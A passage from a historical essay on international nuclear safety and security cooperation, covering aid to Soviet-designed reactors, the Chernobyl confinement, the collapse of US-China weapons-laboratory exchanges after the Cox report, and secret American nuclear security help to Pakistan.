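By November 1999 the donors had committed about $1.9 billion, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2000). The European Union gave the most, $753 million, mainly through TACIS, its aid program for former Soviet states, and PHARE, its program for central and eastern Europe. Russia and Ukraine were to receive about 71 percent of the total. The donors most wanted the riskiest reactors replaced. In 1993 the World Bank and other institutions had estimated that this would cost about $21 billion, more than ten times what the donors had committed by 1999.

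In 1993 the G7 also created the Nuclear Safety Account, a fund for urgent repairs, which the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) managed. The European Community gave 20 million ECU (the unit that preceded the euro), the largest single contribution at the time (CORDIS's *ECU 20 million for nuclear safety*). Bulgaria, Lithuania and Ukraine accepted grants on the understanding that they would close their high-risk reactors under certain conditions, such as finding replacement power. Russia agreed only to new licensing procedures.

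The United States contributed about $545 million. The Energy Department handled equipment and training, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission advised its foreign counterparts, some of whom badly needed support. A Ukrainian regulator earned $40 to $80 a month, less than the operators he inspected. The Energy Department reported that its program had trained more than 6,000 plant staff, installed seven simulators and finished fire protection work at five sites. Staff at Ukraine's Khmelnytskyy plant said simulator training had let them handle a real incident without shutting down, avoiding $600,000 in lost electricity sales.

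These figures cover what the donors delivered, not how much the risk of an accident fell. The plants had only recently begun to record standard safety data, so there was no baseline. Owners increasingly cited calculated accident probabilities as proof that their reactors were safe, although American specialists warned that such results were uncertain and easy to manipulate. Experts from 32 countries and organizations concluded in 1999 that safety had improved, with Hungary and the Czech Republic ahead and Russia last. Many represented governments that had given or received the aid, but Russia's low mark suggests that they were not simply praising their own work.

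### Liability, delays and the auditors

By May 1994 the donors had pledged $785 million but completed only 7 percent of the projects by value, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1994). One cause was that American and European contractors refused to start without protection from lawsuits, as they had in the weapons programs. A reactor accident could bring claims from several countries. For a commercial project in the Czech Republic, the US Export-Import Bank guaranteed a $317 million loan so that Westinghouse could fit Western technology to a Soviet-designed plant. Some members of Congress worried about American liability for an accident there, and neighboring Austria doubted that the plant would be safe (GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1995)).

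Foreign policy also caused delays. In January 1999 the United States sanctioned the Russian institute that had designed the RBMK, for helping Iran with missile or nuclear technology. The Energy Department had to suspend about $2 million in contracts with the institute, and a safety assessment of a reactor at Kursk stalled.

Auditors also criticized how the Americans spent the money. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1996) noted that the Energy Department expected its program to cost about $500 million but had no plan for spending it. By 1999 the department had $78 million unspent, and Congress cut its next request by more than half. The department and the commission had by then spent about $54 million managing the program and $15 million on fire safety, while Ukrainian plants still needed some 2,000 fire doors. Other money went to offices in Paris and Tokyo and to robotics equipment that Ukrainian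 officials had not asked for.

The department's most disputed project was a laboratory in Slavutych, the town where Chernobyl's workers lived. The department said the laboratory had helped persuade Ukraine to close the plant. GAO doubted this because the laboratory hoped to employ about 100 people and the plant employed 6,000. GAO had the better case on the numbers, but the State Department had a fair point that GAO defined the program too narrowly, since closing a reactor removes more risk than installing fire doors.

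### Upgrade or close

An upgrade can raise the total risk of an accident if it keeps a reactor running much longer, just as weapon locks can if they lead to more days on alert. Suppose, for illustration, that a reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year and that an upgrade removes two-thirds of that risk.

| Upgrade | Years until closure | Total risk of an accident |
|---|---|---|
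| No | 5 | 0.5% |
| Yes | 5 | 0.17% |
| Yes | 20 | 0.67% |
| No | 20 | 2.0% |

The upgrade cuts the risk of an accident by two-thirds if the owner would have run the reactor for 20 years anyway. But if the owner runs it for 20 years instead of 5 because of the upgrade, an accident becomes more likely, since the break-even point is 15 years.

Safety experts from Austria, Finland, Sweden, Britain and the IAEA told GAO that the aid had encouraged owners to keep the reactors running. In May 1999 Russia's economy minister thanked the donors for helping to modernize its plants, including those the donors wanted closed. But the owners had much stronger reasons than foreign aid to keep the reactors running. Nuclear plants produced 14 percent of Russia's electricity in 1997, 47 percent of Ukraine's and 83 percent of Lithuania's, and they heated nearby towns. An EBRD official admitted that the bank's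 grants were too small to decide whether a reactor closed. Russia would almost certainly have kept its reactors running without the aid, so the upgrades there probably reduced the risk.

Donors tried to avoid the dilemma by refusing parts that would extend a reactor's life. For this reason, the Energy Department turned down a Russian request in June 1999 to replace a main steam isolation valve at a Model 230 plant. That valve shuts off the steam line in an accident. If the plant was going to run anyway, the refusal left the people living near it less safe.

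### Where the reactors closed

| Plant | Highest-risk reactors | Main inducement to close | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, Ukraine | 1 RBMK still running in 2000 | G7 agreement of 1995, with about $2.3 billion in expected loans and grants | Closed in 2000 |
| Ignalina, Lithuania | 2 RBMKs | EU membership | Closed in 2004 and 2009 |
| Kozloduy 1–4, Bulgaria | 4 Model 230s | EU membership | Two closed by 2003, two in 2006 |
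| Bohunice V1, Slovakia | 2 Model 230s | EU membership | Closed in 2006 and 2008 |
| Metsamor, Armenia | 1 Model 230 | Possible loan of about $70 million for a gas plant | Ran on past the agreed date of 2004 |
| Kola, Kursk, Leningrad and Novovoronezh, Russia | 10 of both types | None | No closing dates agreed; several still running two decades later |

The prospect of European Union membership led Bulgaria to close four reactors that an earlier grant had failed to get closed. In 1993 Bulgaria accepted a $28 million equipment grant and agreed to close them by 1998 if it had enough replacement power. It did not have enough, and the reactors kept running. Bulgaria closed them after the Union made closure a condition of membership, according to Novinite, a Bulgarian news site. Lithuania had likewise promised in 1994 to stop one reactor by mid-1998 unless its regulator issued a new license, and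 the regulator issued one. Slovakia agreed to the Union's closing dates in November 1999, before any donor had tied money to them.

EU members and other donors paid much more to close Soviet-designed reactors than they had to upgrade them. By the end of 2023 the fund for dismantling the Kozloduy reactors and replacing their power had received over €1.2 billion, according to the EBRD, and the similar fund for Ignalina had received over €841 million.

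Ukraine had no early prospect of European Union membership, so it bargained over replacement power. The EBRD approved a $215 million loan to help finish two newer Soviet-designed reactors, on condition that Chernobyl had closed permanently (Nuclear Engineering International). The United States planned to spend about $30 million on a heating plant for the workers who would dismantle the station. The local fire department held up the heating plant's permits because Chernobyl's managers owed the department money.

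### The Chernobyl confinement

Seven months after the accident, Soviet workers finished a concrete and metal shelter, known as the sarcophagus, around the ruined reactor. They had rested part of it on the wreckage, and it developed holes and cracks. In 1997 the G7, the European Commission and Ukraine set up a fund to make the site safe. Engineers assembled a giant steel arch, the New Safe Confinement, at a distance from the reactor and slid it over the sarcophagus in 2016. Its purpose was to keep radioactive dust in and to let crews dismantle the sarcophagus and the reactor underneath. The designers meant it to last 100 years, according to UA.News' *G7 countries will help repair the damaged shelter*.

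On 14 February 2025 a Russian drone with an explosive warhead hit the arch. It pierced both layers of cladding, tore a hole of about 15 square meters, and damaged about 200 square meters of panels (Типовий Київ's *500 млн євро потрібно для ремонту конфайнмента ЧАЕС* (2026)). Firefighters took weeks to put out the fire, and Ukraine ended the emergency on 7 March. In December 2025 the IAEA reported that the arch had lost its main safety functions, including its ability to confine radioactive material, though its supports and monitoring systems were intact (h.ua's *Відновлення конфайнменту ЧАЕС* (2026)).

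Radiation at the site has stayed within normal limits. The greater danger is slow corrosion of the steel by moisture entering through the damaged cladding. The EBRD wants to start the main repairs in 2028 and finish by 2030, at a cost of at least €500 million. The EBRD (2026) announced that 14 countries and organizations pledged €303 million at a conference in Paris on 9 November 2026. The bank's president, Odile Renaud-Basso, does not expect Russia to contribute but has suggested that the cost could later form part of any war reparations, according to УНІАН's *Потрібні ще сотні мільйонів євро*.

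## American–Chinese laboratory exchanges and their collapse

In the 1990s the American weapons laboratories also tried to work with China's. American officials felt less urgency than they had about the former Soviet Union, because China was not breaking up, and they worried more about espionage. A formal program began in 1994 and dealt mainly with guarding nuclear material. It ended in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and nobody has managed to restart it.

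### From Los Alamos to Lop Nur

Twelve Chinese scientists toured Los Alamos in July 1978, six months before the two countries established full diplomatic relations. They came to discuss basic physics, and Yang Fujia of Fudan University in Shanghai lectured on the surface of a 2,500-year-old sword. Few people, even in China, knew that Yang was also close to the founders of the Chinese bomb program. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes how Yang later arranged much of the contact between Los Alamos and Chinese weapon scientists. Hecker ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and pushed for the exchanges himself.

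Harold Agnew, who had studied weapon locks for Congress in 1960, was director of Los Alamos at the time of the 1978 visit. At a banquet in Washington the following January, the physicist Wang Ganchang asked about his interests, and Agnew answered "defense science", not knowing that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first bomb. Yang later invited Agnew to China. He had by then left Los Alamos for private industry. He lectured in Shanghai in 1980 and agreed to return if he could see Lop Nur, the nuclear test site in northwest China.

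In 1982 he became the first Westerner to visit it. He walked through the tunnels, watched crews drill and took home pieces of rock for Los Alamos to analyze. The rock could help seismologists estimate the yields of Chinese tests. His hosts asked him many questions about American weapons, and he said he told them very little.

### The request for locks

During that visit, Chinese specialists asked for help with permissive action links (PALs), and Agnew took the request to Washington. Energy Department officials turned it down, telling him that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very shortsighted.

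The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a weak legal argument against helping China, because its ban on assistance does not cover the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes, and China is one of them. The Atomic Energy Act was a more serious obstacle, but it had not stopped Kennedy's officials from describing the general idea to Moscow, and an American could have given the Chinese the same description.

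Ding places a Chinese request for PALs after the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. A government that has just faced mass protests may want them because it doubts that every unit guarding its weapons will stay loyal. But if Agnew's account is right, the Chinese first asked seven years before the protests, so the unrest could only have renewed their interest. Agnew got his refusal from officials in one department, and Hecker describes no White House decision either then or after 1989. Leaving the question open was probably easiest, because a president would have had to defend giving weapons technology to a government that had just crushed a protest movement, or accept some responsibility for leaving the weapons unlocked if he formally refused.

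In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues told the Energy Department that China might already have received help with PALs from Russia. If it had, the American refusal to share them had kept nothing from China. They also concluded that China had designed its weapons mainly for reliability and relied on careful handling to keep them safe. The warheads apparently were not one-point safe and did not use insensitive high explosive, and PALs would not have fixed either problem.

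### What each side feared the other would learn

The visits grew more sensitive. In June 1988 Yang brought five weapon scientists to Los Alamos, including Yu Min, whom the Chinese call the father of their hydrogen bomb. The Tiananmen protests delayed a trip to China planned for 1989 until the following year, when John Hopkins, a former head of nuclear testing at Los Alamos, toured Lop Nur and other weapons sites with his wife Adele, a chemist, and three colleagues who worked on foreign intelligence. Hecker believes the Chinese knew that only the Hopkinses were full-fledged weapon scientists.

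In February 1994 General Qian Shaojun and Hu Side, who was about to take over the China Academy of Engineering Physics, toured Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. They asked to see the Nevada test site in return for the visit to Lop Nur, but the Energy Department refused, although China had by then opened its test site to Americans twice.

Most officials in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and about China's possible links to the nuclear and missile programs of Pakistan and North Korea, while the Chinese worried about revealing details of their past nuclear tests. In 1996 the Americans proposed that both sides study the seismic signals from mining blasts, to help distinguish the blasts from nuclear tests. According to Prindle's *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998), the institute that had run China's tests declined because the data might have helped the Americans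 work out the yields of past explosions. The Americans already had Agnew's rocks, so the institute had good reason for concern.

Even safety was hard to separate from new weapons. In October 1994 Hecker led a Los Alamos delegation to the academy's main site at Mianyang, in Sichuan province. His hosts said they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer, and they carried one out at Lop Nur that week without his knowledge. Hecker cites a 2025 history by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, who found that this test demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads, which later allowed China to put several on one missile. In July 1996, however, China tested a device with insensitive high explosive, which was a safety improvement. An American who advised on the safety of the new warheads would also have been helping China develop them.

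### The formal program

In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, asked the Energy Department to set up scientific contacts with the Chinese weapons institutes. Hecker wanted to begin with basic science and work up to weapon safety, as the laboratories were doing with Russia. At first the State Department limited the program to arms control and nonproliferation. Six American agencies supervised it, and each country paid its own costs. Prindle, who managed Sandia's China projects, pointed out that the program had much less money than the Russian one.

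The laboratories held workshops in 1996 to choose topics and began joint projects in 1997. At a workshop in Beijing that August, American scientists explained to their Chinese counterparts how they advise the US government on which nuclear exports to control. China issued new export rules the same week. Eighteen people traveled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend the workshop. A Chinese participant concluded that his academy should advise the Chinese government in a similar way, since its staff knew which technologies were critical. The American embassy valued the workshop as its only access to the military side of China's nuclear program.

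The largest project was a demonstration in June 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian center near Beijing. The Chinese supplied a vault containing real nuclear material, along with the instruments for measuring it, and the Americans supplied intrusion sensors, accounting software and a computer that displayed entries and alarms. None of this equipment revealed anything about warheads. Chinese officials and managers could see how the parts worked together, much as Russian managers had at the 1995 demonstration at Sarov.

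Protecting nuclear material was of limited interest to the people who designed weapons. Hu later told Hecker that only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 employees worked on this and related tasks, and that the rest wanted to collaborate on fundamental science. As with France in the 1970s, the help that Washington found easiest to approve was not the help its partners most wanted. Los Alamos hoped that successful projects would earn permission for more, but the scandal came less than two years after the first joint projects.

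### The Cox committee

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate American companies that launched satellites on Chinese rockets. Representative John Spratt explained in *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that three such rockets had failed within 38 months, and that technology had reached China without a State Department license during the inquiries that followed. Loral later paid $14 million and Hughes $32 million over export violations.

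That October the committee extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, a warhead for American submarine missiles. By Hecker's account, the evidence covered seven warheads in all. Notra Trulock, the Energy Department's head of counterintelligence, blamed Chinese spying and poor security at the laboratories, and he became one of the committee's main witnesses. According to the Los Angeles Times' *House Report on Spying Leans Toward Dire Side*, another senior Energy Department official gave a Senate committee a much milder assessment of the damage, but the Cox committee relied heavily on the more alarming one.

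The committee published its unclassified report on 25 May 1999. It alleged that China had stolen design information on every warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles, and on the neutron bomb, a weapon meant to kill mainly by radiation. The committee expected China to use this information in its next generation of weapons. It also judged that security at the laboratories did not meet even minimal standards.

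### What the evidence supported

A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah had reviewed the intelligence that spring. It concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, including at least basic design information on the W-88 and several other modern American warheads. The information had probably sped up Chinese work by showing designers which paths to concentrate on. (Negative guidance had offered the French a similar shortcut.) But the panel thought China was more likely to have used the information in its own designs than to have copied American ones. It saw no sign yet that China's deployed missiles used stolen information, and it advised the government to assess the value of scientific contacts before giving them up.

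The most detailed rebuttal came in December from Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*, a collection of essays from Stanford University. They found that the committee had published no evidence for its sweeping charge of theft except the informant's story, which they described as data on a single warhead. The committee also had not traced any Chinese weapon to an American source or defined the minimal standards it said the laboratories had failed to meet. They thought the two best-known cases, the neutron bomb and the W-88 warhead, mattered less than the committee implied. The neutron bomb, which the United States had developed to stop massed tanks, offered China no advantage against American cities. The W-88 was about thirty years old, and its designers had not needed the advanced computer models that the committee feared China might steal.

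The Stanford scholars had a stake in the matter. Wolfgang Panofsky had worked closely with Chinese physicists since the 1970s, Marco Di Capua handled Chinese affairs at Livermore, and their editor, Michael May, had once directed that laboratory. Their complaint about missing evidence was also hard to test because the committee had kept part of its report secret.

China had the W-88 information by 1995, while it was still testing smaller and lighter warheads, and could have used it in its last tests before it stopped testing in 1996. This leaves a gap in their argument that, without nuclear tests, stolen information was extremely unlikely to give China a new generation of weapons. It also makes the Jeremiah panel's view, that espionage sped up Chinese work without replacing it, more convincing than the committee's view or that of its strongest critics.

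The exchange program had little to do with any of this.

| Charge | What investigators established | Link to the exchange program |
|---|---|---|
| China obtained secret information about the W-88 | True, at least for basic design information | None shown; the informant appeared in 1995, before the first workshop |
| China stole neutron bomb secrets and used them | China tested a neutron bomb in 1988; the committee published no evidence tracing it to American secrets | None shown; the test was six years before the program began |
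| A Los Alamos scientist gave warhead secrets to China | Never proven; prosecutors did not charge him with it | None shown |
| Satellite companies passed on rocket technology | Two companies paid to settle alleged export violations | None |
| American and Chinese weapon scientists met without proper controls | Six agencies supervised the meetings | Direct, but the records of the program contradict it |

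The last charge was more a suggestion than a finding. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* replies that elaborate controls had been in place from the start. The table does not rule out that China learned secrets through the looser contacts of the 1980s, since nobody has established how it obtained the W-88 information. If it did, that would have been a reason to watch visitors more closely, which the formal program did. The committee also never weighed the losses it alleged against what Americans had gained from the contacts, as Panofsky complained in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*.

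### The case against Wen Ho Lee

On 6 March 1999 the *New York Times* reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos and that the FBI suspected a Chinese American scientist there. Two days later the government announced that it had fired a Los Alamos employee for serious security violations, and officials identified him as Wen Ho Lee.

Nine months later a grand jury indicted Lee. Prosecutors accused him of moving huge amounts of restricted information to a computer that others could easily access, but did not accuse him of giving any of it to China. Even so, they persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement without bail by arguing that his release would endanger the nuclear balance. In 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one felony count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge released him with an apology. That September the *Times* admitted that its coverage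 had trusted government sources too much.

Lee's offense was still serious. Hecker, who thinks the espionage charge has never been proven, calls the violations egregious and says the guilty plea understated them. They went on for years, including while the FBI was watching Lee. Preventing such violations required tighter control of the laboratory's own computers, which canceling workshops in Beijing did not provide.

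### How much China owed to theft

Hecker disputes the common American belief that China built its weapons mainly by stealing secrets. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, before it had any contact with the American laboratories. He accepts that spying helped, but argues that Chinese scientists cared less about the details of particular weapons than about how Americans ran their laboratories, trained young scientists and checked computer codes against experiments. What a country learns about running a laboratory can stay useful for generations, long after information about one warhead is out of date.

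The academy's later history supports him. In 1994 Hecker found primitive facilities at Mianyang. By 2026 the academy had about 23,000 staff, its own graduate school, and most of the types of machines that American laboratories use to study warheads without testing them. It built much of this after the exchanges ended. China has conducted only 45 or 46 nuclear tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States, and Hecker doubts that it can field warheads much more sophisticated than those it tested in the 1990s.

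His argument could also alarm supporters of the committee. If the most valuable thing China learned was how a good weapons laboratory works, then friendly visits may have given away more than any stolen drawing. But Hecker's account suggests that China learned most of this through students and researchers who went home after years at American universities. The formal program's short workshops on vault locks and export rules were a poor way to learn such things, so ending the program would do little to stop China from learning them.

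Ending the program did not isolate the academy either. Specialists from Snezhinsk had visited Mianyang in May 1993 to calibrate pressure sensors of a kind weapon designers use, and Russian and Chinese weapon scientists were still cooperating in 2020. They worked mainly on weapons-related science. Hecker found little sign in Russian sources that they discussed security or safety, the subjects the Americans had wanted to raise.

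### Why the laboratories did not resume

After the committee published its charges, the Chinese government broke off all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories, and Congress and American agencies also discouraged contact. In January 2004 Hu told Hecker that he wanted to resume contact, but General Qian insisted that a senior American official first state in writing that the past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial".

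Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, tried to get such a letter approved. He could persuade the Bush administration to say that the cooperation was legal but not that it was beneficial, and he gave up after several attempts in 2005 and 2006. Barack Obama said in 2008 that he supported resuming the exchanges, but his administration did not write the letter either.

Qian's condition was partly personal. The Chinese press had spread the committee's charges, and many readers believed them. Hu said that even the friends and relatives of scientists who had spent their lives on the bomb, the missiles and the satellites now thought they had copied the Americans. The government held a gala and gave the scientists medals. A sentence about mutual benefit would have revealed no American secrets, but a president who approved it would have contradicted the committee in writing. Nextgov's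 *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported Hui Zhang's suggestion that year to restart with less sensitive work, but the weapons laboratories did not resume the exchanges.

### Civilian work and the Center of Excellence

Cooperation recovered with civilian Chinese partners, who did not design weapons. In 2005, American and Chinese specialists held another demonstration of nuclear material security near Beijing. Before the 2008 Olympics, they improved protection at 11 facilities holding radioactive material near the venues.

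From 2009 American and Chinese engineers also worked to replace the bomb-grade fuel in small research reactors that China had built in five other countries. The old fuel was uranium enriched to about 90 percent, and the new fuel was enriched to about 13 percent. To keep each reactor working as well as before, they had to put about 11 kilograms of uranium in the core instead of 1.1. The United States paid $1.7 million and built a facility in China for testing the new cores, and China paid for the conversions. Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress (2020), in *The Little Known Success Story of U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation*, record that the partners converted the reactor in Ghana in 2017 and the one in Nigeria in 2018. Those in Iran, Pakistan and Syria still used the old fuel in 2020.

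The most visible result is the Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security, a training and testing site about 35 kilometers from Tiananmen Square. At the first Nuclear Security Summit in 2010, China promised to build such a center, and the two governments agreed in January 2011 to do it together. It opened in March 2016. Guards, inspectors and technicians from across the region learn how to test alarms, respond to an attack and catch smugglers there. In *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations*, Pregenzer (2011), a senior scientist at Sandia, writes that the planners modeled the center's test facilities largely on Sandia's. She hoped the center might one day be used for military nuclear security too, since the same principles apply.

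Some of that may have happened without the Americans. Hecker believes that the academy's weapons sites learned better practices from China's civilian institutes, but he admits that Americans cannot be sure how much the sites adopted, because they lost their direct contacts in 1999.

### Unofficial contact

After moving to Stanford, Hecker resumed contact with the weapon scientists. From 2014 to 2020 the university held workshops with Chinese specialists, most of them from the academy's Beijing institute, which does theoretical work on warheads. The workshops first covered smuggled nuclear material and "dirty bombs", which scatter radioactive material with ordinary explosives, and later turned to North Korea's nuclear program. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) explains that the organizers avoided most disputes over sensitive technology by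 discussing threats and what a security system must do, leaving each country to build its own. The organizers assumed that China could by then build whatever equipment it needed. The pandemic interrupted the workshops in early 2020.

American and Chinese experts have also met several times since 2018 in a separate unofficial dialogue. They met at the Center of Excellence on 28 and 29 July 2026, when rivalry between the two governments had halted official talks on nuclear security (NTI 2026). NTI, an American nonprofit, hosted the meeting with a Chinese arms control association and the state center that runs the site. Thorpe, a fellow at NTI, writes that both delegations firmly opposed military strikes on nuclear facilities. They also discussed the 2027 review of the treaty on protecting nuclear material and security rules for small modular reactors, which could lose much of their cost advantage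 if they need extra protection. None of the three hosts designs nuclear weapons, and the published accounts of the meeting mention neither warhead safety nor the locks that Chinese scientists had asked Agnew about in 1982.

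## Nuclear security help to Pakistan

When Chinese scientists asked Agnew for weapon locks in 1982, China was one of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes. Pakistan never joined the treaty and first tested nuclear weapons in 1998. After September 2001, American officials feared that terrorists might get hold of Pakistan's weapons. They secretly paid for better protection around the weapons but refused to share any device that goes inside a warhead.

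### The tests, the coup and the scientists

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan responded with six tests on 28 and 30 May. The United States had cut off military and financial aid to Pakistan over its nuclear program in 1990, and it added sanctions after the tests. In 1999 India and Pakistan came close to full-scale war over Kargil, in Kashmir. Former Clinton administration officials said that the Pakistani military had begun preparing nuclear missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2016).

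In October 1999, General Pervez Musharraf overthrew Pakistan's civilian government. The coup was bloodless, but Todd Sechser warned in an article for the Carnegie Endowment (1999) that future revolts could involve nuclear arms. He thought Washington should declassify basic information about permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks that American officials had described to Moscow in 1962.

The fear that scientists would share what they knew, which locks and fences could not prevent, had a firmer basis. In August 2001 Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudiri Abdul Majeed, who had retired from Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan and discussed bomb design and devices for scattering radioactive material. Pakistan detained both men after American officials raised the matter, and put them under house arrest in 2002 without charging them. In 2004 it became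 public that A.Q. Khan, a leading figure in the Pakistani bomb program, had supplied uranium enrichment technology to Libya, North Korea and Iran.

As the United States prepared to attack the Taliban in Afghanistan, Musharraf's government was unsure whether the Americans would also strike Pakistan's nuclear weapons if it refused to help. Musharraf reportedly hid the arsenal from them by moving it to at least six secret new locations. At about the same time, the United States offered to help Pakistan guard it.

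### The secret package

The United States spent about $100 million on the program in its first six years. In *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*, the American nonproliferation specialist Jeffrey Lewis (2010) gives the fullest description of what the money bought, listing intrusion detectors, radiation monitors for doorways and gates, and equipment for tracking nuclear material. According to press reports, the United States also openly provided helicopters and night-vision goggles, which may or may not be part of the $100 million.

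The spending came to about $17 million a year, while the US Energy Department spent an average of $200 million a year to protect nuclear material in the former Soviet Union. But most of the estimates Lewis considered plausible put Pakistan's arsenal at only about 100 warheads.

American officials modeled the training on Cooperative Threat Reduction, the program for the former Soviet states. The Sandia laboratory trained about 200 Pakistanis, who went home and trained others. The Americans also helped Pakistan set up a system for vetting people who work with nuclear weapons. Similar help in Russia had included alcohol tests and polygraphs, while Pakistan's system paid more attention to personal finances and religious attitudes.

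Reuters' *U.S. helps Pakistan protect nuclear arms* reported that the administration hid the money in secret parts of the federal budget. NBC soon made the help public, describing in February 2004 an American "Liaison Committee" that met every two months and was helping Pakistan develop secret authorization codes for its arsenal. An American official replied in Dawn's *US helping protect N-assets* (2004) that the law and the Non-Proliferation Treaty prevented "any direct involvement" with the weapons, and that the two sides had only discussed in general terms how Pakistan safeguards nuclear material.

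Both accounts could be partly right. An adviser can explain how to manage authentication codes without knowing anything about the warhead, but a code that unlocks a weapon requires a device in the weapon or its launcher.

The *New York Times* also learned of the program but held its story for three years at the administration's request (NPR's *U.S. Helping Pakistan Guard Its Nuclear Arsenal* (2007)). It published the story on 18 November 2007, as Musharraf's grip on power was weakening, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *The Times‘s Three-Year Silence on Pakistan’s Nukes* (2007). NBC had already reported the outline, so the article's main news was the cost of the program and the argument inside the government over PALs.

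### How far Washington could check

Pakistan attached three conditions to the help:

- It would not accept any intrusion that it considered unwarranted.
- It would choose the technology.
- Its Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages the nuclear arsenal, would receive the equipment.

American officials could therefore confirm that they had delivered a detector, but could not find out where Pakistan installed it. They could not visit the weapon sites or meet the people who worked there. In Russia, Americans eventually saw nearly all the permanent warhead storage sites. Air Commodore Khalid Banuri of the Strategic Plans Division called access to Pakistan's weapons facilities a "red line", and said his country had accepted some training and "rudimentary equipment".

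In 2009 Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former head of intelligence at the Energy Department, said there was little transparency about how Pakistan spent the funds, but he still thought them "money well spent". That is a reasonable judgment about this type of equipment, because an unused detector would waste American money without helping anyone build a bomb. Training is also harder to divert than hardware, and Sandia's staff could see what their students had learned.

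Congress worried more that the aid might free Pakistani money for the country's nuclear program. A law of October 2009 required regular reports on whether American assistance had helped Pakistan expand that program, either directly or by letting it shift its own funds there. The concern applied much more to American aid as a whole than to the nuclear security program, which Lewis put at about 1 percent of the total. That share implies that Pakistan received roughly $10 billion in American aid.

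### The American refusal

Washington debated sharing warhead protection with Pakistan at least twice, after the 1998 tests and after September 2001. According to the *Times* account reproduced in *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007), government scientists wanted to share the technology because they considered Pakistan's arsenal among the most vulnerable to terrorists. Officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that the transfers would violate both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and American law. The United States therefore withheld permissive action links (PALs) and other safeguards that have to be built into the warhead, such as environmental sensing devices.

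Article I of the treaty was a more serious obstacle with Pakistan than it had been with China, because its ban on helping a state make or acquire nuclear weapons covers Pakistan. Pakistan was still building warheads, and its specialists describe their own coded devices as installed during manufacture, so an American who helped design such a device would arguably be helping to make part of a new weapon. Supporters of sharing could reply that Pakistan already had nuclear weapons and that a lock adds nothing to their power or range.

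Help with environmental sensing devices was even harder to defend. An engineer has to match the sensor to the missile's flight and connect it to the arming circuit, and good advice on this work could also make the warhead more likely to work when Pakistan fired it. The legal objection was much weaker against a general description of either device, which would have given Pakistani designers little they could not find in print.

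Lewis pointed out that determined administrations had found ways around such restrictions before, as Nixon's did to help France, which had not signed the treaty at the time. But Article I's ban on assistance does not cover help to France, so this is a precedent only for getting around the Atomic Energy Act. Lewis also suggested that the United States could get the information to Pakistan indirectly, by declassifying more of it or by giving it to China or France on the understanding that they would pass it on. The second route would only shift the legal problem to China or France, since Article I binds them too. Declassification would avoid singling out Pakistan for help, but it would also inform anyone planning to defeat a lock.

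Some officials feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from the technology. The exposure of Khan's network made this fear more credible, because a design that reached Pakistan might spread to other countries. Officials also worried about rewarding proliferation. That argument was stronger in 1998, when the United States was punishing Pakistan for its tests, than after September 2001, when it lifted the sanctions and began sending billions of dollars in other aid. Secrecy also weakened the argument, because a secret program gave Pakistan little of the public recognition that might tempt another government to build a bomb.

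### The hidden switch and the request for details

Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States turn off their weapons. The fear was sensible from their side, because they kept the weapons to deter India, and an American president might want to disable them in a war between India and Pakistan.

It would have been difficult to reassure Pakistan that the devices contained no hidden circuits. A modern permissive action link (PAL) resists tampering, so an engineer who opens one to look for such a circuit may destroy it. The Americans could have supplied spare copies for Pakistani engineers to take apart, as with the information barriers designed for Russia. But that would have shown Pakistan exactly how the tamper protection worked, the secret the Americans most wanted to keep.

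The suspicion did not apply to a description of the lock, since Pakistani engineers could have used it to build the lock themselves. In Ding's account, the Pakistanis asked only for the general concept, while the Americans wanted details of the weapons' design. He draws on testimony from Feroz Khan, a retired brigadier who had served in the Strategic Plans Division; Neil Joeck, an American South Asia specialist from the Livermore laboratory; and Mahmud Durrani, a retired Pakistani general.

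The Americans had a technical reason for their request, since an adviser must know a weapon's design to say where a lock should go or how a thief might wire around it. But Pakistan could not tell whether a question was meant to help with engineering or to gather intelligence. Lewis thinks this ordinary concern about secrecy may have mattered more than the worry about a kill switch. The French had revealed a good deal about their designs to get American advice, and Pakistan was presumably unwilling to share its designs or make its designers available.

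By 2001, the general idea that Kennedy's officials had offered to Moscow was public. The valuable part was the tamper protection, but neither the United States nor Pakistan would disclose enough to work on it together.

### Whether to help a newcomer

Agnew thought the United States should help any country that acquired nuclear weapons keep them under control. Refusing to help does not disarm a country that already has the bomb, and an unauthorized explosion would be as destructive in a new nuclear state as in an old one.

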